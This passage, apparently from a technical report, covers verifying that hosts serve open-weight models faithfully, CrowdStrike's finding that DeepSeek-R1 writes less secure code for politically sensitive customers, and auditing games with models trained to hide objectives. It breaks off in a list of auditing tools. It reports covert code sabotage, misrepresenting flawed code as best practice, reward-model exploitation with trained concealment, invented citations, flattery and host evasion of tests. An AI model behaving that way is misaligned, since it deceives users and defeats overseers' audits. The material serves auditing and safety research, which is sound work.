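Tool calls turned out to be only part of the problem. After the release of K2 Thinking, users reported unexpectedly low benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. It then made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a "top-p" of 0.95, which limits the choice to the likeliest tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability. It also found wide differences between its own service and others on LiveBench, a general benchmark. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the result, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot released alongside Kimi K2.6. It consists of six checks:

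| Check | What the model has to do | Fault that the check exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Answer requests with various settings | The host does not enforce the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in pictures, in a five-minute trial | A broken connection between images and the model |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about many kinds of image | Wrong preparation of images before the model sees them |
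| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics at length | Errors in the key-value cache, or damage from compressed weights |
| K2VV ToolCall | Decide when to call tools, and call them correctly | Wrong decisions about tools, and invalid calls |
| SWE-Bench | Complete whole programming tasks as an agent | Failures of the whole agent, without pointing to one component |

A host must pass the pre-verification before it runs the other tests. This order makes sense because a wrong temperature could lower every later score and look like several different faults. The mathematics test is included because its long outputs can reveal errors that short ones would hide. A serving program stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and small errors in the cache may become noticeable only after thousands of tokens. Some of the damage from quantization, the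 compression of weights into less precise numbers, may also become noticeable only in long outputs.

Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run the whole set of checks one after another on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or about 240 chip-hours. A hosting company can do that when it launches a model, but it is less likely to do it again after every routine change, even though a routine change to load balancing made Claude's routing error much worse. The five-minute image test and the tool-call test are more practical for frequent use. Outsiders cannot run Moonshot's version of SWE-Bench because it depends on an isolated test environment that Moonshot has not released.

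A host can use the six checks to learn that something is wrong and roughly where to look, but it still has to find the cause. Moonshot therefore also works with the developers of three serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers, to fix faults in the programs themselves. It gives hosting companies early access to new models so that they can test their systems before customers use them. In a preview of its support for the later Kimi K3, vLLM (2026) wrote that it had been a launch-day partner for several Kimi models and had worked with Moonshot's engineers on, among other things, the accuracy of K2's tool calls. A fix in vLLM reaches many hosts, including ones Moonshot doesn't know about, provided they install the update.

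### The same weights with different scores

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, like Kimi, performed differently across hosts. OpenAI released the model's weights in August 2025, and within days the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had tested it on several hosts. The company ran a set of competition mathematics problems 32 times on each, always requesting high reasoning effort. Willison (2025) recorded the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six hosts scored 93.3 per cent, Amazon 83.3, Microsoft's Azure 80.0, and CompactifAI, which specialises in heavily compressed models, 36.7.

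A Microsoft employee explained that Azure got its result because it was running an older version of vLLM, which ignored the setting for reasoning effort and ran every request at medium. An outside benchmark had detected the fault, but the explanation came from the host, which knew what software it was running. By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3 per cent. Amazon was at 80.0, and Willison had found no explanation for its low score. OpenAI added a compatibility test to its published code to help hosts check, among other things, their tool-calling templates.

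Artificial Analysis began making this kind of comparison regularly on 4 August 2026. According to its launch announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the Endpoint Accuracy Index compares each host's service, or "endpoint", with a reference deployment that Artificial Analysis runs itself from the official weights. The developer's own service counts as just another endpoint. The tests cover tool calling (500 tasks), hard academic questions (250) and questions about long documents (25, each with around 100,000 tokens of text).

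For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's accuracy by the reference deployment's, then takes the simple average of the three ratios. On tool calling, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22 per cent, against 37 for the reference deployment, a ratio of 59 per cent. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be (59 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 86. An operator building an agent should therefore check the tool-calling score separately, since the average would make the problem seem much smaller.

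The causes Artificial Analysis found were mostly ordinary configuration problems. Some hosts of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the strictest limits reduced scores on the academic questions to half the reference or less. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested effort, much as Azure had done a year earlier. Endpoints that scored below the reference generally produced shorter output, so operators can look for signs of trouble by counting tokens, without knowing the right answers. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

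A score above 100 per cent may be due to chance, or the service may be doing something useful that the published instructions leave out. To test for chance, Artificial Analysis repeats each test and uses the variation in results to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, allowing for uncertainty in both the endpoint's score and the reference's. It reports a significant difference only when the whole interval lies above or below 100 per cent.

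Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the changes made on 9 November 2026. The long-document test now runs 25 times instead of 10, which should narrow its confidence interval by about 40 per cent if the variation between runs stays the same. The update also corrected the answers to two of the test's 25 questions. The extra runs give a better estimate of how a host does on those questions, but no more information about how it does on other documents.

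The new version still showed large differences between hosts. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts, of which ten scored between 97 and 104 per cent of the reference. The lowest were Groq at 90, Together AI at 81 and Google Vertex at 78. In August 2025, Together had been among the best hosts for this model and Amazon Bedrock, which now had the highest score, among the worst. The two rounds used different tests, so they don't measure how much either company changed, but they do suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on last year's ranking.

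### What makes a good reference deployment

A reference deployment is useful only if other people know exactly how it is configured. For Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis publishes the type and number of chips (eight Nvidia B300s), the version of SGLang, the precision of each group of weights, and the parsers for the model's reasoning and tool calls. A host whose score falls short can compare this list with its own configuration, or build the same deployment and swap in its own components one at a time. Artificial Analysis follows developers' published instructions for running a model, so those instructions affect the reference deployment.

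Even a careful reference can contain bugs. For Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from Meta, Artificial Analysis had to separately fix SGLang's tool-call parser. Without the fix, the reference might have scored lower on tool calling, and hosts with the same bug would have appeared to match the official weights. In August 2025, Anthropic's own service was also a bad standard for judging other copies of Claude.

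Comparing K2 on vLLM with Moonshot's service showed everything that customers would lose by switching to vLLM, including the benefit of the Enforcer. A comparison with a self-hosted copy of the plain weights would have been fairer to the host, but it would not have revealed that the Enforcer existed. A host with access to both references could first check that its own copy matched the plain weights, then attribute the remaining difference from Moonshot's service to the developer's unpublished processing.

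### Testing whether two services run the same model

Benchmarks can miss differences that leave the average score unchanged. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a stricter test, which checks whether a service produces the same range of answers, in the same proportions, as the published weights. The test needs only black-box access to the host's service. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from a reference copy of the model, then calculates how much the two sets differ.

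The distance is the "maximum mean discrepancy", or MMD. For a single prompt it is

MMD = E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] + E[*k*(*h*, *h*′)] − 2E[*k*(*r*, *h*)]

Here *r* and *r*′ are two answers from the reference, *h* and *h*′ are two from the host, and E stands for the average over all such pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin had the most success with a simple version that counts the positions where both answers have the same token or character. If the host and the reference give the same mixture of answers, a reference answer resembles a host answer as much as it resembles another reference answer, and the terms cancel.

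Suppose the reference replies "cat" half the time and "car" half the time, while the host always replies "cat". Two copies of "cat" agree in three positions, and "cat" and "car" agree in two. On average, two reference replies therefore agree in 2.5 positions, two host replies in 3, and a reference reply and a host reply in 2.5. The MMD is 2.5 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 0.5. No single reply from this host would look wrong, but the host never gives the model's other reply, "car".

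With real samples, the MMD will rarely be zero even for identical models, so the tester needs to know how large it could be by chance. One method is to pool the two collections of answers, split them at random into two new collections and recalculate the MMD, repeating this hundreds of times. If the real value is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the services differ.

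In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, the authors tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They counted both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's but none of Together AI's. The authors disclose that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and state that they had not shared the results with the company before publication.

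Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama model was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But a different mixture of answers is not necessarily worse. On a programming test, the MMD accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences. An operator whose host fails the MMD test still has to find out whether the difference matters for the operator's own task.

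### Honest hosts that fail the test

Hosts often add their own system prompt, which changes the wording of answers without changing the weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five models locally with added system prompts. The 2024 test wrongly reported a different model in 67 per cent of cases, and a newer test did so in 53 per cent. *DiFR* (2025) explains the newer test, which ranks each answer from a host among many answers, usually 100, that a local reference copy gives to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

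Wang and colleagues instead compare the tools that models choose. They offer a model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, in 20 situations, and repeat each situation 50 times. Models differ in their choices, and a system prompt affects these less than it affects wording. The wrong-report rate fell to 7 per cent, and in another experiment the method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. However, it counts missing and malformed tool calls as separate outcomes, so a fault like vLLM's original one might also make the right weights look like another model. An operator could still use the result, since either problem is a reason to complain, but couldn't tell from it whether the host had switched the model or broken it.

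*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses another weakness of the earlier tests, which can miss a host that sends only some of its requests to a cheaper model. Legitimate changes in settings, such as a different temperature, tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The method adjusts for the shift, then counts the unlikely answers that remain. It sets its alarm threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

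The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on any of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model produced a tenth of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of models and settings. In one combination, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model running on its developer's platform, the method never detected it, even with 400 requests.

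*API-TAIL* also found that the developer of Qwen, another family of open-weight models, applies a penalty on its own service that discourages the model from repeating words. The service failed the test unless the tester included such penalties among the legitimate configurations. Like Moonshot's Enforcer, the penalty made the official service different from the official weights, so a host would have had to know about the penalty to match the service.

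Other recent methods need less output or give more specific results. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers, since different models favour different options when asked to choose at random. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which studies companies that resell access to models, also estimates the share of requests that went to a substitute. Compressing the weights is the memory saving that most tempts hosts, and it is among the hardest changes to detect from outside. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether a tester can tell 4-bit from 16-bit weights depends on the model and the questions.

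A dishonest host could also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, one of several evasions that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from the machine about what it is running, would make this harder, but it requires the host's cooperation. Most of the faults in Kimi and gpt-oss were not attempts to deceive anyone, and an ordinary test is enough to detect such faults if someone runs it after the host's last change.

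### Faults that every copy shares

All these comparisons depend on the reference being right. If the official weights contain a fault, a host that runs them accurately will reproduce it, yet still score close to 100 per cent with an MMD near zero. Comparing the host with a reference deployment can then show that the host is not to blame, but it cannot reveal the fault.

K2 sometimes called tools that were not on offer. vLLM, SGLang and several commercial hosts all produced valid calls at about the same rate, between 72 and 76 per cent, so a tester who compared only these services would have had no reason to look further. Moonshot's service stood out only because its Enforcer suppressed the invalid calls.

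The validity check did not depend on that contrast. It compares each call with the list of tools in the request, so it would have caught the invalid calls even if every copy had made them. But the F1 score measures agreement with Moonshot, so it would have missed a bad decision that all copies shared. Finding a fault in official weights requires a standard that doesn't come from the model, such as a schema, a correct answer or a written rule about what the model should do.

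The same problem can arise when hosts and private users download weights that somebody other than the developer has compressed, as many do. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents compressed models in public collections that do not work as released. Everyone who downloads the same broken file will get matching checksums and similarly bad answers. The host can still find the fault without the developer's help by comparing the file with the developer's original weights.

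If the original weights are flawed, there may be no undamaged copy anywhere. A tester can use a schema to catch an invalid tool call or an answer key to catch a wrong sum, but neither would reveal that a model writes worse code for some customers than for others. To find that, the tester has to suspect which customers might be treated differently and compare the answers the model gives them.

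## DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code: a fault found without the developer

CrowdStrike, an American security company, made such a comparison with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote insecure code more often when its system prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. CrowdStrike worked without DeepSeek's help. It had good grounds for blaming the model's weights, but it could not establish how the fault got into them.

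### One changed phrase

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography. The system prompt always described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added a customer, a place or group, or both to this prompt, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code.

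CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the system prompt. Its published lists give that number if it combined 12 general settings (such as a healthcare provider, an industrial control system or no setting) with nine options for the place or group (including none), then added 13 named organisations on their own. Each model received 50 tasks five times with each version, which makes 250 prompts per version and 30,250 in total.

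A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator graded 85 randomly chosen answers in the same way. Judged against the human's grades, the second model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

With nothing added to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike states that several other additions also had statistically significant effects, but gives no rates for them.

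CrowdStrike describes two examples. When the prompt mentioned a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code that contained secret values and was not valid PHP, the language requested. R1 still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. Without that phrase in the prompt, it wrote a secure version. In the second example, R1 built a working web app for a Uyghur group but left out any check on who was logged in, so anybody could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time, while apps for a football fan club had milder ones.

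### How much 250 answers can show

The rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent. CrowdStrike did not publish the test behind its claims of significance. The calculation below is a reconstruction from its percentages, and assumes that the baseline and the Tibet prompt each had 250 answers, all independent of one another:

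z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

0.231 is the average of the two rates. The result gives a p-value of about 0.03, so if the phrase had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 16 percentage points.

This would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only one phrase, but it compared 120 versions with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, about six would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to about 0.04 per cent. The Tibet prompt would have needed a rate of about 33 per cent to pass. The published comparison falls far short of that, though the correction is strict, particularly as CrowdStrike had reason to suspect political topics in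 advance.

Treating the answers as independent could overstate or understate the strength of the evidence. Five answers to the same task tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence about coding in general than answers to five different tasks would. But both groups of answers came from the same 50 tasks, and comparing the two rates task by task might give stronger evidence. Checking this would require the individual answers.

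CrowdStrike may have better evidence than it published. Tibet apparently appeared in 12 versions of the prompt, giving 3,000 answers to compare with 3,000 that mentioned no place or group. With that many answers, even a rise in insecure answers from 19 to 22 per cent would give a p-value of about 0.004, and the correction for multiple comparisons would cover only eight places and groups. The claim that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong makes the code less secure could therefore be sound, even though the one published comparison is weak.

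The judge's error rate of 9 per cent is larger than the measured gap, but errors unrelated to the prompt would make the gap look smaller. For example, if the judge were right 91 per cent of the time on both secure and vulnerable code, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.2. It would be a worse problem if the judge graded code that mentioned Tibet more harshly, because code often repeats the customer's name in comments and page titles. CrowdStrike does not say whether it removed such clues.

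### The missing rates

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter from the website Lawfare, Uren (2025) called the result concerning but suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking. He asked why the company had given a rate for industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet, and assumed the missing rates were less bad.

Figures from September 2025 are a partial answer to him. The Washington Post reported on CrowdStrike's research that month, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats some of the numbers. R1's code had flaws 22.8 per cent of the time when it was for an industrial control system and 42.1 per cent of the time when it was for the Islamic State. CrowdStrike therefore did not build its November report around its most dramatic number.

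But the earlier figures also weaken the Tibet result. If 22.8 per cent is the rate for an industrial control system with no place mentioned, adding Tibet raised it by only 4.4 points, to 27.2 per cent. By the same calculation as before, the p-value is about 0.26, which is no real evidence of an effect. Nearly half of the published rise would then come from mentioning an industrial control system rather than Tibet. The two reports may have used different runs or different definitions of a flaw, although both percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 250 (57 and 68).

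The Islamic State result is much stronger statistically. R1 refused 61 per cent of those requests, which would leave about 98 answers containing code. Even with that smaller sample, the p-value is about 0.0003, which just passes the strict correction. But the result is weaker evidence of a specifically Chinese bias, since developers in many countries train models not to help terrorists. CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on Western models, and publishing the rates for those models would show whether they also write worse code for the Islamic State.

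### Attempts to repeat the experiment

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes work with a colleague at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. An AI judge graded the code from 1 to 5, and they saw no noticeable difference. Nor did they see one after giving the judge simpler yes-or-no questions about particular weaknesses. A third test avoided AI judges altogether by using a program that scans code for known flaws, on 282 samples from a published benchmark, with the same result.

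The researchers also checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. R1 solved problems normally even for an invented company devoted to promoting Falun Gong, and began to refuse only when they linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

These experiments were too small to rule out an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported. If the true rates are 19 and 27.2 per cent, a comparison with 100 answers in each group will find a significant difference only about 28 per cent of the time. The number of answers needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance is

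n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. This comes to about 415 answers per group, or about 1,000 with the correction for 120 comparisons.

The two teams also seem to have measured different things. In the first test, the judge rated 85 per cent of R1's ordinary code as vulnerable, compared with 19 per cent in CrowdStrike's study. Such a high starting rate left little room for a trigger to make the code worse. A commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was very insecure. CrowdStrike had not published its full tasks or its instructions to the judge, so the MATS researchers had to write their own. They acknowledged that they had no security background. Their result doesn't refute CrowdStrike's, but it gives reason to doubt that the effect is large and easy to find.

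*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined whether a user's stated demographic background affects the code that other models write. A scanning program found 916 security issues in 16,117 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Neither that model nor Google's Gemini 2.5 showed a systematic pattern by background. Irrelevant personal details therefore do not always make code less secure, but the study did not test political triggers, and almost all the issues in gpt-oss-120b's code were minor.

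A result closer to CrowdStrike's came in October 2026 from Hirundo, a company that sells modified models. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that Qwen3-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was 19 per cent more likely to write a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The rates were 70 and 59 per cent, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. This supports the general idea that a customer's identity can affect code security, but it does not replicate the R1 study. The results also differ for American customers, for whom R1 wrote its most secure code in the tests reported in September 2025.

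### Ruling out a filter

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always agreed. Someone who got such a refusal in DeepSeek's own app could not tell whether it came from the weights or from a filter DeepSeek had added. CrowdStrike itself ran the published 671-billion-parameter model without any external filter, and concluded that the refusals were built into the weights.

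The same argument applies to the insecure code. A fault in the serving stack, such as a bad chat template, should have affected both the baseline and the Tibet prompts, so the remaining explanation is the weights.

*R1dacted* (2025) also found censorship in the weights. The researchers took 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 gave evasive answers full of praise for China to 12.9 per cent of them and refused 0.5 per cent. This may mean that later training strengthened R1's censorship. However, the researchers had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would have looked less censored.

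### What the written reasoning revealed

Anyone who runs R1 can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. For the Falun Gong requests it refused, R1 first wrote a detailed plan for the task, often with system requirements and pieces of code. Sometimes it also wrote that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping might be against policy, then that it would focus on the technical question. It then answered with a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike called this behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch".

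The traces rule out one innocent explanation, that R1 misunderstood the task or didn't know how to do it. They don't explain why R1 refused, because the written reasoning was leading towards helping, so an investigator who read only the reasoning would have expected it to help.

CrowdStrike published no reasoning traces for the insecure code, although these might be more informative. If R1 planned a login check and then left it out, the fault would lie between the plan and the answer. If the plan also lacked the check, the trigger would have affected the work earlier. A host that saves both the trace and the answer can count how often each happens without DeepSeek's help.

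It is less certain that hosts can rely on such traces in newer models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered written reasoning a useful but imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning will find it hard to hide anything there.

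By November the outlook was worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, partly because they can do more without writing anything down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A host should therefore treat a suspicious trace as a lead to test by changing the prompt, and an unsuspicious trace as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

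### Possible causes

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to determine why the code got worse. It thought it unlikely that the model had been deliberately trained to write insecure code, and suggested emergent misalignment instead. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use this term for when a model learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour in training and then shows worse and different bad behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

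In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers at a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

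CrowdStrike hypothesizes the reverse, that political training led to insecure code. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply with Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". R1 could then have learned negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs" and written insecure code when prompts contained them.

This resembles the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, in which a model seems normal until something in the prompt resembles the bad training examples. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They also produced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, using insecure code and bad security advice.

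Training a model on ideological answers about one subject can also shift its answers on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning or left-leaning answers to economics questions, and its answers on crime, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same direction. The training answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. But the model remained about as good at school mathematics, and the study did not measure code security, the part of CrowdStrike's hypothesis that most needs testing.

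To test whether political training could make a model's code less secure, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of an open-weight model on pro-government answers about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong that contain no code, and a second copy on neutral answers to the same questions. If only the first copy then wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned those subjects, political training would be a possible cause. Showing that it was the cause in R1 would require DeepSeek's training examples and copies of the model saved before and after the political training. If R1 already wrote less secure code for such prompts before that training, the hypothesis would be wrong.

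The Washington Post raised other possible explanations, including deliberate sabotage and a shortage of training material from places such as Tibet. Another possibility, given the high refusal rates, is that training R1 to refuse certain groups also worsened the answers it did give them.

| Possible cause | What a host could test | Evidence DeepSeek would have |
|---|---|---|
| Political training with unintended effects | Fine-tune copies of another model on political or neutral answers | Political training examples; copies from before and after |
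| Deliberate sabotage | Little; flawed code alone does not reveal intent | Examples or scoring rules that reward flawed code for certain groups |
| Too little material from some regions | Try equally obscure places that are not politically sensitive, such as Bhutan | The make-up of the training text |
| Side effect of training R1 to refuse | Weaken the refusal habit in a copy and test its code again | Refusal examples; copies from before and after |

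CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a smaller model made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. Because both models are published, a host could also run the same prompts on the original Llama model and compare the results. If the original did not show the biases, training on R1's answers must have been enough to introduce them, although this would not explain how R1 acquired them.

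Hirundo's work on Qwen3-Coder offers some evidence that the cause is political. Luria reports that the gaps disappeared after the company removed what it calls the model's "CCP alignment", and that the model still built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks. This suggests that someone other than the developer can repair open weights. But removing political training could change both refusals and learned associations, so the result does not distinguish the first explanation in the table from the last. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, though it has released the modified model so others can check.

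Investigators who had the training examples could try to trace the behaviour to its source. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explores one method, which compares the weight changes that individual training examples would cause with those associated with harmful answers. A host with only R1's weights cannot make this comparison. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so a Chinese regulator might be able to get an explanation that an American host could not. DeepSeek had not responded to the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published its article.

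### Red-teaming by operators

CrowdStrike advises companies to test an AI agent thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. Operators know what their own system prompts contain, so a hospital in Taiwan can compare its real prompt with one that leaves out the location instead of testing 121 phrases. A single comparison does not need the strict correction used for testing many phrases. The hospital would need about 415 answers from each prompt to detect a gap like the one CrowdStrike reported.

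The hospital should choose its tasks and define vulnerable code before it sees any answers, and remove any mention of the location from the code before a judge grades it. It should also count refusals separately, because if a model refuses the hardest requests, the remaining code may look safer. The test requires only black-box access, so even customers of a closed model can run it, whether they are a small software firm or the US Department of War.

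An operator that finds a gap can start by deleting the trigger from its prompts, since a request for hospital code rarely needs to include the hospital's location. This may not be enough for an agent that also reads the customer's name in files and emails. Adding an instruction to write secure code may not help either. When Hirundo tried that with Qwen3-Coder, apps for the American contractor were still 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than apps for a neutral customer.

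CrowdStrike chose political topics because the bias was fairly easy to anticipate, and it warned that other models might react to different trigger words. Investigators with no initial suspicion may need auditing tools that search a model for hidden behaviors, and some of these tools require access to the model's weights.

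## Experiments on what access an investigator needs

CrowdStrike suspected political topics from the start. Researchers use auditing games to learn how an investigator could manage without such a hint. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and a second team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. The first team can then check the answer, which nobody can do with certainty in most real incidents.

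### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* mentions that it put chocolate into every recipe and asked for tips.

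All these habits came from a single objective. Marks and colleagues had trained their model to exploit the mistakes of reward models wherever it could, and to hide that it was doing so. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which imitates human raters and scores the language model's answers. Reward models make systematic mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit.

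Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, following the same three stages of training:

1. The model read invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. It then practised exploiting most of these biases. The researchers left five out of the practice, and the finished model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as a list of habits.
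3. An automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, and further training favoured answers that concealed the objective. Confessions became very rare, even when the interrogator already knew the secret.

The game showed that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show what access they need. Three of the four succeeded, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. Comparisons between teams are even weaker evidence. If one team lacked a tool the others had, and the tool were useless, a single failure would still fall on that team one time in four. The teams may also differ in skill, and no team can play again once it knows the answer.

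AI agents can play the same game as often as researchers like, because each run starts afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, examine its activations and search its training data won 13 per cent of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a model they had not been tuned for.

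### Fifty-six models with secrets

AuditBench replaces the one model with 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

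Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, roughly by example and by description. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the models then confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 per cent of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51 per cent. To make the models harder to audit, the researchers collected confessions with an automated interrogator and had another model rewrite them without the admissions. One method of concealment training, supervised fine-tuning, taught the models to copy the rewritten answers. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also taught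 them to avoid the original confessions. In the March version of the models, KTO cut the confession rates to about 1 and 2 per cent respectively.

The experiments used 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a second model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

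### The tools

In the simplest set-up, the agent could only write a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation. Each of the other 12 set-ups added one tool.

Three of these tools change the text that the model continues:

- With **prefilling**, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to carry on from there. The answer might begin with an announcement that debug mode is on and that the assistant's main instruction is to do something, which the model then has to name.
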